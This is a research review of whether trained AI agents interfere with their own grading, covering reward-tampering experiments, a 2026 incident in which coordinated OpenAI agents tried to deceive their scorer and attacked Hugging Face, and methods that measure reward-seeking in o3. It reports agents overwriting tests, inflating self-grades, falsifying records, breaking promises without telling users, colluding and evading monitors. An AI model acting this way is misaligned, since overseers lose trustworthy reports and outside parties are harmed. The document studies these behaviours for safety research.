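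One commenter thought this was close to an honest test, because a schemer or an influence-seeker would be foolish to cheat so openly. One of the researchers disagreed, because the model often persuaded itself that it wouldn't be caught or that the developers wanted it to cheat, so it wasn't knowingly accepting exposure in return for reward. It might also have judged, correctly, that developers rarely retrain a model over a toy example. The researcher concluded that nobody could tell which type the model was. That seems right, because the test separates the types only if the model believes both the offer and the consequences.

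Developers would have evidence besides such tests. Redwood suggests keeping some high-quality checks out of training and using them only to look for cheating. An agent that cares only about the present episode may also reveal itself, since it has no later chance to take its reward and no reason to fear the consequences.

### Training away the warning signs

If developers catch an agent tampering and train against it, the agent may lose the motive to tamper. Or it may keep the motive and learn to distrust tests presented as honest, or to tamper only when nobody will find out. The same training could also favour schemers and influence-seeking agents, which had avoided detection.

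This could happen even if developers only discard bad models. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 60 of 100 candidate models seek reward on the episode, 20 seek influence and 20 are aligned. An honest test catches 54 of the reward-seekers and none of the others. The share of aligned models rises from 20% to 43%. But influence-seekers now make up 77% of the remaining misaligned models, up from 25%, and running the test again won't find them. Training against the test could be worse than discarding models that fail it, because a model that would have failed may learn to pass without becoming aligned.

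Redwood Research argues that commercial pressure makes this likely. A developer whose training keeps producing visibly misaligned models can release one anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* adds that developers can't reward a capable model for not trying to get a high reward. Each time the model sees a conflict between what developers intend and what the grader rewards, and does what the grader rewards, training strengthens that choice.

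How often this happens is an open question. In the discussion of the o3 experiment, the commenter thought OpenAI's later safety training had reduced the cheating mostly for the right reasons. The researcher replied that the released o3 still cheated, and that part of the improvement came from the model recognising when it was being tested.

### What remains of the ideal agent

Redwood Research keeps the old theory's central inference, that an agent which plans for reward has reason to take control of the reward process. It drops the assumption that training must produce such an agent, and the agent it describes usually has a much smaller goal. AIXI seeks as much reward as it can get over its whole future, and Cohen's agent goes on protecting its camera for a million years. An agent that wants a high score on one coding task has no such long-term goal, and Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking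 AIs* suggests that developers could often satisfy it easily by giving it the score. It also doesn't share a goal with its copies, so one copy would readily report another for a reward.

These limits depend on how much the agent counts as one episode. Carlsmith also warns that an agent might want to stop anyone from ever editing its stored score, which would give it a reason to hold power indefinitely. Redwood expects a sufficiently capable fitness-seeker to take control anyway, once force becomes a more reliable way to get its reward than trusting people to provide it. For very powerful agents, Redwood's forecast is therefore close to that of Bengio and colleagues.

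AIXI's goal also never changes, but Redwood thinks a fitness-seeker's goal might. An agent that wants reward may, in a setting with no grader, reflect on what it wants and adopt a more ambitious goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out such reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motives.

A more immediate weakness is that the model fits almost any behaviour in training. If an agent cheats, it could be a fitness-seeker, a schemer or a bundle of habits. The model makes distinct predictions only when researchers change what the agent can do or what it believes.

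### Where the three positions part

The three positions disagree about whether trained agents interfere with their grading when they can, whether they act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and whether training meets the theory's assumptions.

Interference alone would be weak evidence of planning, because habit can also produce it. If a model changes its behaviour when it learns that its grader rewards something different, habit is a less likely explanation. OpenAI has published experiments that try to change a model's beliefs about its grader. But the idealized theory and the selection view both predict that the model's behaviour would change with those beliefs. To distinguish the two views, researchers need to know how far ahead the agent plans and whether training explored enough for tampering to emerge.

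| Point of disagreement | The idealized theory applies again | Reward mainly reinforces | Training selects for scoring well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents interfere with grading when they can? | Yes, once they understand the reward process and can get away with it | Rarely; they mostly exploit badly specified tasks | Often, but some types hold back if they expect detection |
| Do beliefs about what the grader rewards drive behaviour? | Yes, across tasks | Mostly not, though training could produce this | Yes for fitness-seekers and schemers, much less for bundles of habits |
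| Does training meet the theory's assumptions? | Increasingly, as agents grow more capable and plan further ahead | No; agents don't explore enough, and reward need not become their goal | In part; selection for high scores is strong, but the goal may cover only one episode or action |

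## Whether trained agents interfere with their own grading

All three positions allow for some tampering, so a single case does little to show which is right. How often agents tamper, and whether training had already rewarded them for it, is more informative. The update formula predicts that an agent rewarded for tampering in training will learn to tamper, as it would learn any other rewarded habit. An agent that tampers at its first opportunity, without ever having been rewarded for it, is closer to the one that Bengio and colleagues fear.

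### Tampering without earlier practice

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic looked for spontaneous tampering by training language models in a series of increasingly gameable environments, then testing them in one where they could rewrite their own reward function. The models sometimes did so, in fewer than 1% of attempts, although nobody had trained them to (recounted in Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, 2026). Retraining them not to game their environments didn't eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless. In the coding example, rewriting the reward function would mean changing stage 3, the grader's code.

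TurnTrout cites this experiment to show that models hardly ever tamper, which is a fair reading of the rate. But these models had never been rewarded for rewriting a reward function. Even at a rate of one in a thousand, a training run of a million episodes would include about a thousand in which tampering could be rewarded.

The models' earlier training is a bigger obstacle to generalising from this experiment. It exposed them to a series of gameable environments, so they may have learned to look for the weak point in any task. Uuk and colleagues doubt that such a curriculum would arise naturally. They rate the strength of the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", based on this experiment and one study of specification gaming. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025.

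In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested more recent models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of puzzles that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017 to study safety problems in much simpler agents. Each puzzle is a small grid, given to the models as text. Several puzzles have both an observed reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

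Only one of the nine puzzles involves tampering with the reward function's input. The agent should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The reward function stays intact but receives false observations, as it does when the agent of Everitt and colleagues covers its view with fake diamonds. In the coding example, this kind of tampering belongs to stage 2, where the grader takes its readings.

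Without any training on the puzzle, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in hidden reward. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 and 3.64. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it evidently gained nothing from the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao take the gaps between observed and hidden reward as a sign that the two GPT models exploited the false picture.

The models may well have used the bucket, but probably not to get reward. Their instructions mentioned neither a goal nor a reward. The highest possible observed reward is also about 55, and an agent that understood the bucket and wanted reward would have come much closer to that than 13.

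In another puzzle, one tile may switch the agent off, and the hidden score rewards an agent for not avoiding it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an object to collect. A misunderstanding can therefore make a model look either obedient or like a tamperer.

### When tampering pays in training

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. During training, the models could also overwrite the function that runs the tests, though no prompt suggested this. Overwriting it is tampering at stage 2 of the coding example, because the model replaces the tests themselves.

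Wu and Tang chose these two models because both came out before outcome-based reinforcement learning became a standard part of training, so any tampering would come from the experiment and not from earlier training of the same kind. As controls, they trained the same models on the same problems without giving them access to the tests. They later repeated the main experiment with two newer Qwen3 models, whose developers had already used outcome-based reinforcement learning.

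The table gives the results after training. Wu and Tang measured tampering on new problems with the test function open to every model, including the controls. They measured honest solving with the test function closed.

| Model | Access in training | Tampering rate | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
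| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 79.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 75.2% | 14.0% |

Outcome-based training alone didn't produce much tampering. The control models were trained on the same kind of reward but couldn't change the tests during training, and they rarely changed them when they later could. Almost all of the tampering came from models that could change the tests while they were being rewarded for the result.

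From the first training step, a large share of attempts replaced the test function, but the replacements contained real checks, which the model's own code usually failed. After about ten steps, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they replaced the test function again, this time with print statements, which always pass. Wu and Tang saw this pattern in both original models with five random seeds.

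The early attempts look more like ordinary programming than a plan to get reward. People who write a function often write tests for it too, and a model that was planning to get reward would not write a test that its own code fails. Training then strengthened the kind of test-writing that earned reward.

This is how Turner thinks reward works, but it weakens his argument that agents are unlikely to happen upon tampering. These models came close to it from the start, presumably because their pretraining included a lot of code. An agent doesn't need to find tampering through random exploration if it has already learned most of the steps in pretraining.

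Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to tampering because they got too little reward from solving problems honestly. To test this, they trained the models on easy and medium problems instead. Phi-4-mini now solved enough of them that it never went back to tampering, while Llama, which solved fewer, still did. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, and tampering took over sooner when the limit was lower.

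The update formula already reinforces tampering most strongly when honest attempts fail. GRPO, the algorithm Wu and Tang use, strengthens this effect because it divides R − b by σ, the standard deviation of the scores for that problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, all of them compile, and one passes by tampering. The tampering attempt scores 3.5 whether or not any honest attempts pass. But its multiplier is about 3.9 if every honest attempt fails and about 0.9 if eight of them pass, so the update strengthens it more than four times as much in the first case.

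Wu and Tang say their setting is not meant to represent how developers normally configure coding systems. Developers can usually stop a model from editing its tests by simpler means than changing the training method. The 99.9% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often commercial models tamper. It shows that small models with no special tendency to seek reward will tamper almost every time once they can edit the tests and training rewards them for it.

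*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used a wider range of loopholes. It describes four games in which models trained by reinforcement learning could earn reward in unintended ways. They could behave safely only in situations that resembled a test, claim too often that their answers were correct, copy text to raise their score on an automatic metric, or change a score field that the environment left exposed. Changing the score field is tampering at stage 4, the stored score, and copying text is specification gaming.

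The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, but Phi-4-mini lost most of its ability to solve LeetCode problems when it learned to tamper. Developers who watch only for falling performance would have caught Phi-4-mini but missed some of the models in the ICML study.

### Letting the model choose its score

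A model has the most direct access to its reward when it writes the number itself. Africa and Ting (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B this access in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* During 500 rounds of training, the models classified film reviews, solved single-digit arithmetic problems and wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories.

Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In the control condition, an external measure of quality set the reward. In the honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was its reward. Models tend to overrate their own work even when their grades don't affect the reward, so without the honest condition, any high grade would look like an effect of the reward.

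On summaries, the self-grades exceeded the external measure by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. About 0.37 of the 0.92 gap therefore comes from control of the reward, and the rest from ordinary overconfidence. Llama's summaries were also much worse, scoring about 0.05 on the external measure compared with 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral inflated its grades too, but still got 75% of the arithmetic problems right.

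Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best choice under three assumptions. Tampering always gives the maximum reward of 1, honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1, and the agent can tamper at any time. With a discount factor γ, an agent that always tampers earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible earns at most r + γ / (1 − γ). Tampering immediately earns at least 1 − r more, whatever the value of γ. In Cohen's argument, an agent may need to plan far ahead before it is worth testing whether tampering works. Here tampering is certain to work, so even an agent that cares only about the present step should tamper.

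The experiment's result is consistent with the proof, but it doesn't show that the models reasoned like the agent in the proof. A self-grade is a few characters of text, and the update formula made high grades more likely whenever they came with a high reward. This would have happened even if the model didn't represent the grade as its reward.

Whether these models tampered is also debatable. By Everitt and colleagues' definition they did, since the designers relied on them to grade honestly. But any grade they gave became their reward, so they could not avoid influencing it. Their case is very different from that of a model that opens a file its task gives it no reason to touch.

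### Habits or plans

So far, a habit explains the tampering about as well as a plan does. Some of Çağatan and Zhao's reinforcement learning experiments allow a closer look, although none used the tomato puzzle and the behavior they found is specification gaming. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the grid puzzles.

In one of these, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a small track and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped back and forth over a single arrow. In the two larger models, observed reward levelled off at about 22, while hidden reward ended near 0. Training produced this gap, since the models had previously scored badly on both measures and shown no such gap.

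Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the highest possible observed reward is about 50, which a model can reach by completing laps, as the designers wanted. The models earned less than half of that because they never tried a full lap. An agent that maximized reward would have completed the laps, so the failures don't seem to come from the "strong prior toward reward-maximizing behavior" to which Çağatan and Zhao attribute them.

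Çağatan and Zhao tried finer feedback on individual steps in two puzzles, and it made no difference. In one of those puzzles, prompts that urged the model to explore only delayed the same outcome. Turner is right that agents trained this way explore too little to find the policy with the most reward. He expected this to protect them from bad behaviour, but in these puzzles it stopped them from finding the good behaviour.

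Wu and Tang looked for signs of motive in the network's internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in only one idea, such as taking a shortcut, deceiving someone or knowing that an evaluator is watching. For each idea, they averaged the difference in activity between the two sentences of each pair. This gave them a direction along which they could measure the network's activity on any attempt at a programming problem.

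Activity along the shortcut direction rose with tampering. It was higher for a tampering attempt than for an honest one 97% of the time, whereas directions for unrelated qualities such as formality distinguished the two little better than chance. The directions for deception and awareness of evaluation followed tampering less closely. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent tampering mainly as an opportunistic shortcut.

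This seems to support Turner's side, but the sentences used to build the direction weaken that conclusion. In one published example, a worker closes support tickets without fixing anything in order to "maximize my score". In another, someone includes certain keywords because an evaluator checks for them. Both people are taking shortcuts and aiming at a metric, so a direction built from such sentences can't distinguish a model that prefers easy solutions from one that aims for a high score.

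### What models keep after learning to cheat

A model that learns to exploit a loophole in one task may do the same in others. In the ICML study, exploits transferred to other games only to a limited extent. Models trained on the outputs of a model that had learned to cheat also learned its exploits. In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it.

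Wu and Tang cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) as showing that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour well beyond the cheating that training rewarded. If so, the model has learned something other than a pure interest in its score, because an agent that wanted only reward would have no reason to misbehave where no reward was at stake.

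Punishing the cheating that developers notice doesn't necessarily prevent the rest. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments in which one program graded the model and a second program, the monitor, checked for cheating. A penalty stopped the kinds of cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model still learned the kinds that the monitor missed. Byrnes predicted that punishing lies would likewise stop only the kinds that are detected.

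### A group effort to beat the scorer

Experiments on small models don't settle what much more capable agents would do, but an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

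About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Over five days they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about cheating. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why.

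About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. METR found no sign that OpenAI had built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

The numbers don't give a rate of tampering. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% joined the group, but others may have cheated alone, and many never came across the group. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

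Many of the agents that joined had a task they couldn't complete. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. An agent with such a task could pass only by cheating. This resembles Wu and Tang's experiment, where a scarcity of honest reward drove tampering, except that here no training was reinforcing the behavior that worked.

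Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into anything. But the agents believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its string the wrong way, so instead of just submitting the strings, they spent much of their effort on deceiving the scorer. Some tried to replace their target with an easier one, others worked on falsifying the record, and others looked for ways to interfere with the grading itself.

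In the coding example, an agent that falsified its record would be tampering with what the grader sees (stage 2), and one that interfered with the scorer would be tampering at stage 3. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying their record, and about 7% falsified it on a small scale, apparently as tests. METR saw no general method for falsifying the record succeed during the period it investigated.

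The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents were looking for data there that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, and recorded every motive the attackers expressed.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
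| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or earlier records, though METR found the two motives hard to separate.

These figures are rough. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis and had no time to check the classifications in detail. Its investigators noticed that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. But the agents' interest in the scorer also appears in their reasoning and messages, so the evidence for that interest doesn't depend on the exact counts.

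### What the agents were after

The incident is strong evidence that some capable agents will go to great lengths to interfere with their own grading when they can. It fits poorly with the view that models mostly exploit badly specified tasks. The tasks were seriously flawed, since many were impossible, but the agents responded by targeting the scorer.

The incident took place in an evaluation, where the score earned the agents no reward, so whatever made them try to pass must have come from earlier. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, but it mentions a presentation in which OpenAI said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Training may have rewarded some of this behaviour directly, and if so, habit explains more of it than it appears to.

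The agents were also wrong about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI never checked how the agents had obtained their strings, so they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. They were acting on a belief about the scorer that they had formed after reading the benchmark's paper. A habit of editing whatever file decides the score would not have led them to do this.

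That makes the agents look like reward-seekers, but an agent that wanted to appear to have followed its instructions might have acted the same way. The instructions had also told them to use only the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. Experiments that change only what a model believes about its grader are a better test of reward-seeking.

In some respects the agents behaved like the one in Cohen's 2022 argument, which forms hypotheses about its reward and tests them when it has little to lose by doing so. Near the end of their runs, some agents set up experiments to learn how the scorer would treat their work. One of them considered adding an extra trick to its submission, but left it out after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil the submission in more than 20%.

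The patient agent described by Bengio and colleagues hides its intentions until people can no longer stop it. These agents instead attacked a well-known company, and Hugging Face shut out the last of them within days. In the cases that METR saw, agents that wanted to falsify their record always gave the automated scorer as the reason and never mentioned deceiving people. Agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task, and some expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them.

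A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. Most of them probably never submitted anything, so it is unclear how they would have used what they had learned.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the others. The group needed experiments that could ruin the run of whichever agent carried them out, and it recruited volunteers. Suppose an agent still has a probability p of passing its task, and passing earns a reward of 1. If an experiment ends its run, the agent loses an expected reward of p, and the group's findings come too late to help it. An agent that wanted only reward on its own episode would refuse unless p were 0.

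For many volunteers, p was probably close to 0. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or that believed the scorer would already disqualify them. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects might be "already near zero", so the sacrifice was rational. A low p means an agent loses less by volunteering, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to volunteer. Another agent was reluctant to give up its remaining time, and volunteered partly because it thought this was fair to the others.

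METR also found little sign of free-riding. Hundreds of copies of one model worked together, often for other agents' benefit. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and several handed over their notes as their runs were ending. This contrasts with Redwood Research's earlier suggestion that agents seeking reward on the episode would share no goal with their copies and would readily report one another.

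One possible explanation comes from an OpenAI researcher, who told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If they shared a reward in those cases, helping the group would have raised each agent's own reward, and they may have kept helping in a setting where it didn't. Agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Both explanations are compatible with a strong interest in passing the task, but not with an agent whose only goal is its own reward.

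The incident also does not refute Turner's first prediction, which is about agents that choose a higher reward over finishing their task. Many of the agents in this incident had an impossible task, so they did not face that choice.

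## Whether trained models act on what they believe is rewarded

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on a belief about their scorer, but we can't tell from their actions whether they wanted a high score or only wanted to look obedient.

Behaviour often fits more than one motive in this way. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin or just running right. The same problem arises whenever a grader rewards exactly what developers want, because a model that seeks reward then behaves like one that wants what the developers want. *Physics of RL* describes an extreme case, in which a model scores well by memorising a good action for every training environment, without representing reward at all.

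Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act, and some of those thoughts mention graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain why these mentions are weak evidence of whether a model acts on what it believes is rewarded in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes often has no clear connection to what it then does. In their tests of two versions of o3, the models wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%. Another AI model, which the researchers call noisy, assigned these labels. OpenAI found that by the end of o3's capabilities training, some of the model's reasoning about tests was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought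 it was in training.

A more direct test is to change what the model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### Stating the reward in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's belief about what is rewarded is to mention the reward in the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* does this with a hint that favours an odd number, which conflicts with the plain instruction. The late version of o3 was the most likely to follow the hint, however the researchers worded the instruction.

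Over training, the model increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow the hint when the researchers labelled the number a cost or a loss. This suggests it wasn't just following any conspicuous hint. The behaviour was also more than a shallow reflex. When the researchers wrote the hint in brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable, the late version decoded it in its reasoning and then followed it.

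Warnings had surprisingly little effect. The late version still sometimes followed the hint even when the researchers told it, in increasingly emphatic terms, that this would be misaligned and that they didn't want it. They also told it what percentage of answers someone would check. The model responded somewhat to the percentage, but still sometimes followed the hint when a check was almost certain.

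However, a hint in a prompt is also a kind of instruction, so the model has to infer which of two conflicting requests the prompt's writer means. The researchers present their results as a change in which interpretation the model tends to favor.

Højmark and colleagues found their own prompt tests unreliable for comparing models. Their prompts described a grader that rewards one coding style and another party that prefers the opposite. Both versions of o3 tended to follow the grader's preference, but the late version did not consistently do so more than the early one. In five other prompt tests, the early version sought reward more in two, the late version in two, and they tied in one. The five included an odd-or-even task much like the toy environment, so the increase seen in the toy environment may depend on how the researchers set up the prompt.

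The most likely reason is that models recognise a stated conflict as a test. With GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, the lean towards the grader was 19 points in one comparison and 40 in another when the conflict appeared in the user's message. After the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a hidden test, the lean fell to −9 and −5 points. The late version of o3 was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which would make it respond less to a prompt regardless of any lean towards the grader.

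### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief into the model. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a one-line way to build a list in Python. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model under study has no such behaviour to copy.

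If a model changes its behavior after learning something new about the grader, that doesn't by itself show that it acts on what it believes is rewarded. A model that learns the grader rewards list comprehensions may start writing them because it infers that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions.

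To rule this out, the researchers give the opposite preference to a second authority. In one set of documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, which take several lines. The other set swaps these preferences. They train one copy of the model on each set. In other versions of the experiment, the second authority is OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation instead of users. The regulation serves as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it.

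In their post for OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define the grader gap as

grader gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − rate(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f),

where G is the grader, D is the other authority, f is a feature such as list comprehensions, and "rate" is how often that copy of the model uses f. With invented rates, three different models might give these results:

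| What the copy believes | Model that sides with the grader | Model that sides with users | Model that follows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Grader gap | +30 points | −30 points | 0 |

Any general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates and cancels out of the gap. A gap of 0 could mean either that the model gives equal weight to both authorities or that it ignores both.

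To compare across features, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 60% then counts as 0.4, and a rise from 89% to 99% as 2.5. Without this step, a model that already used comprehensions almost all the time would seem insensitive only because its rate had little room to rise.

### How the gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a run of capabilities training that included no safety training. They used three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or stopping on them. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for every combination of style choice, pair of authorities (six) and direction (two), and tested the copies on 14 coding tasks.

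Averaged over these tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three alternatives (users, leadership and EU law) grew from the early version of o3 to the late one. The researchers estimated the probability of an increase at 1.000 in each case, accounting for random variation in the test samples. The gaps among the three alternatives changed much less. Those gaps should also have grown if o3 had simply become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to whatever authority the documents described.

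The increase was clear on short Python problems but less certain on the agentic coding task, where the model works through programming exercises with tools. The probability of an increase on that task was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the rival. In a task that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The weak result in agentic coding matters because a model has the best chance to tamper in that kind of work. One explanation the researchers offer is that the models recalled the documents less often in that task.

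Differences in recall also complicate the main result. Every version answered direct questions about the grader's preferences almost perfectly, but the late version was more likely to mention them while it worked. When the researchers counted only attempts that recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew, but this left very little data from the early version. On each of ten of the tasks, at most 1.1% of its attempts qualified.

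The models also almost never mentioned the other authorities. In one published transcript, the late version uses single quotes after recalling that graders reward them, but it doesn't recall that OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes. It can't have decided to defy the leadership if it didn't remember what the leadership wanted. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how readily a model thinks of its grader.

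The choice of method is also somewhat suspect. Højmark and colleagues rejected the prompt tests partly because those tests did not show the increase they expected, and they revised the documents and the training recipe many times before the results became reliable. They think it less likely that the tendency stayed the same. The steadier gaps between the other authorities support this view, but the evidence comes from one training run.

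Their explanation for the increase is that working out what a grader wants earns reward in almost any environment, even without much cheating. According to a passage quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, OpenAI researchers who studied models' reasoning about oversight saw very little successful reward hacking over the range of training they examined. A model could learn to think about graders on tasks it does honestly, where guessing what the tests cover is useful, and carry the habit over to tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

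### Promises and reports

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty because a model's choice of quotation marks matters little. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. The test was a coding task that the model could finish only with a certain editing tool. To get the access it needed, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

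| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken the promise in close to 87% of attempts before the researchers trained it on any documents, and the documents didn't make it more dishonest. Believing that its grader rewards honesty led it to keep the promise 91% of the time, although the documents that taught this belief also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, perhaps because they brought honesty to mind.

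In one transcript, the late version recalls in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and concludes that the tests will fail if it keeps its promise. It makes the promise, breaks it and doesn't tell the user. In this case, the model followed the grader even though it had considered the leadership's standard.

In a second task, bad consequences would follow unless the model falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one. These honesty results are better evidence than the style results, because breaking a promise can't be mistaken for good coding style. But there are only two such tasks, and the promise task resembles the situations in the documents, which probably made the grader's preference easier to recall.

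### Models with known aims

Nobody has independent knowledge of what o3 aims at, so the researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to have particular aims. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified all three. The grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points against users.

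On the other three tasks, however, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues say this happened because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the new training had only a weak effect. Their explanation is plausible, and the training did move the model towards users. But it means that a model can become more inclined to please users and still look like a reward-seeker on this measure.

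Redwood Research provided a separate check with two models that had learned to cheat through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The models were rewarded for passing tests on coding problems, and they learned to edit the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the mean gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheats, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another openly available model. Redwood's own impression was that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

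Training the gpt-oss model to tamper seems to have taught it something more general than the form of tampering it had practised, which was editing test files. Learning only to edit test files would not make a model's behaviour depend on whether its grader likes list comprehensions, and the documents never mention test files. The model had also largely stopped editing them. After the document training, the researchers gave it a coding task with one impossible test. It edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, the same as the original model. But it made the impossible test pass in 39% of attempts, against 16% for the original, by writing code that treated that test's input as a special case.

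This result can't fully serve as evidence both that the method works and that models trained to cheat become reward-seekers, because each conclusion depends on assuming the other. Redwood's separate impression of the two models provides some outside support, though Højmark and colleagues call that support mild.

### Noticing a grader

Anthropic has looked for related signs inside its own models, and Højmark and colleagues summarise the findings from the system cards it publishes with new models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and this difference grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed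 the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

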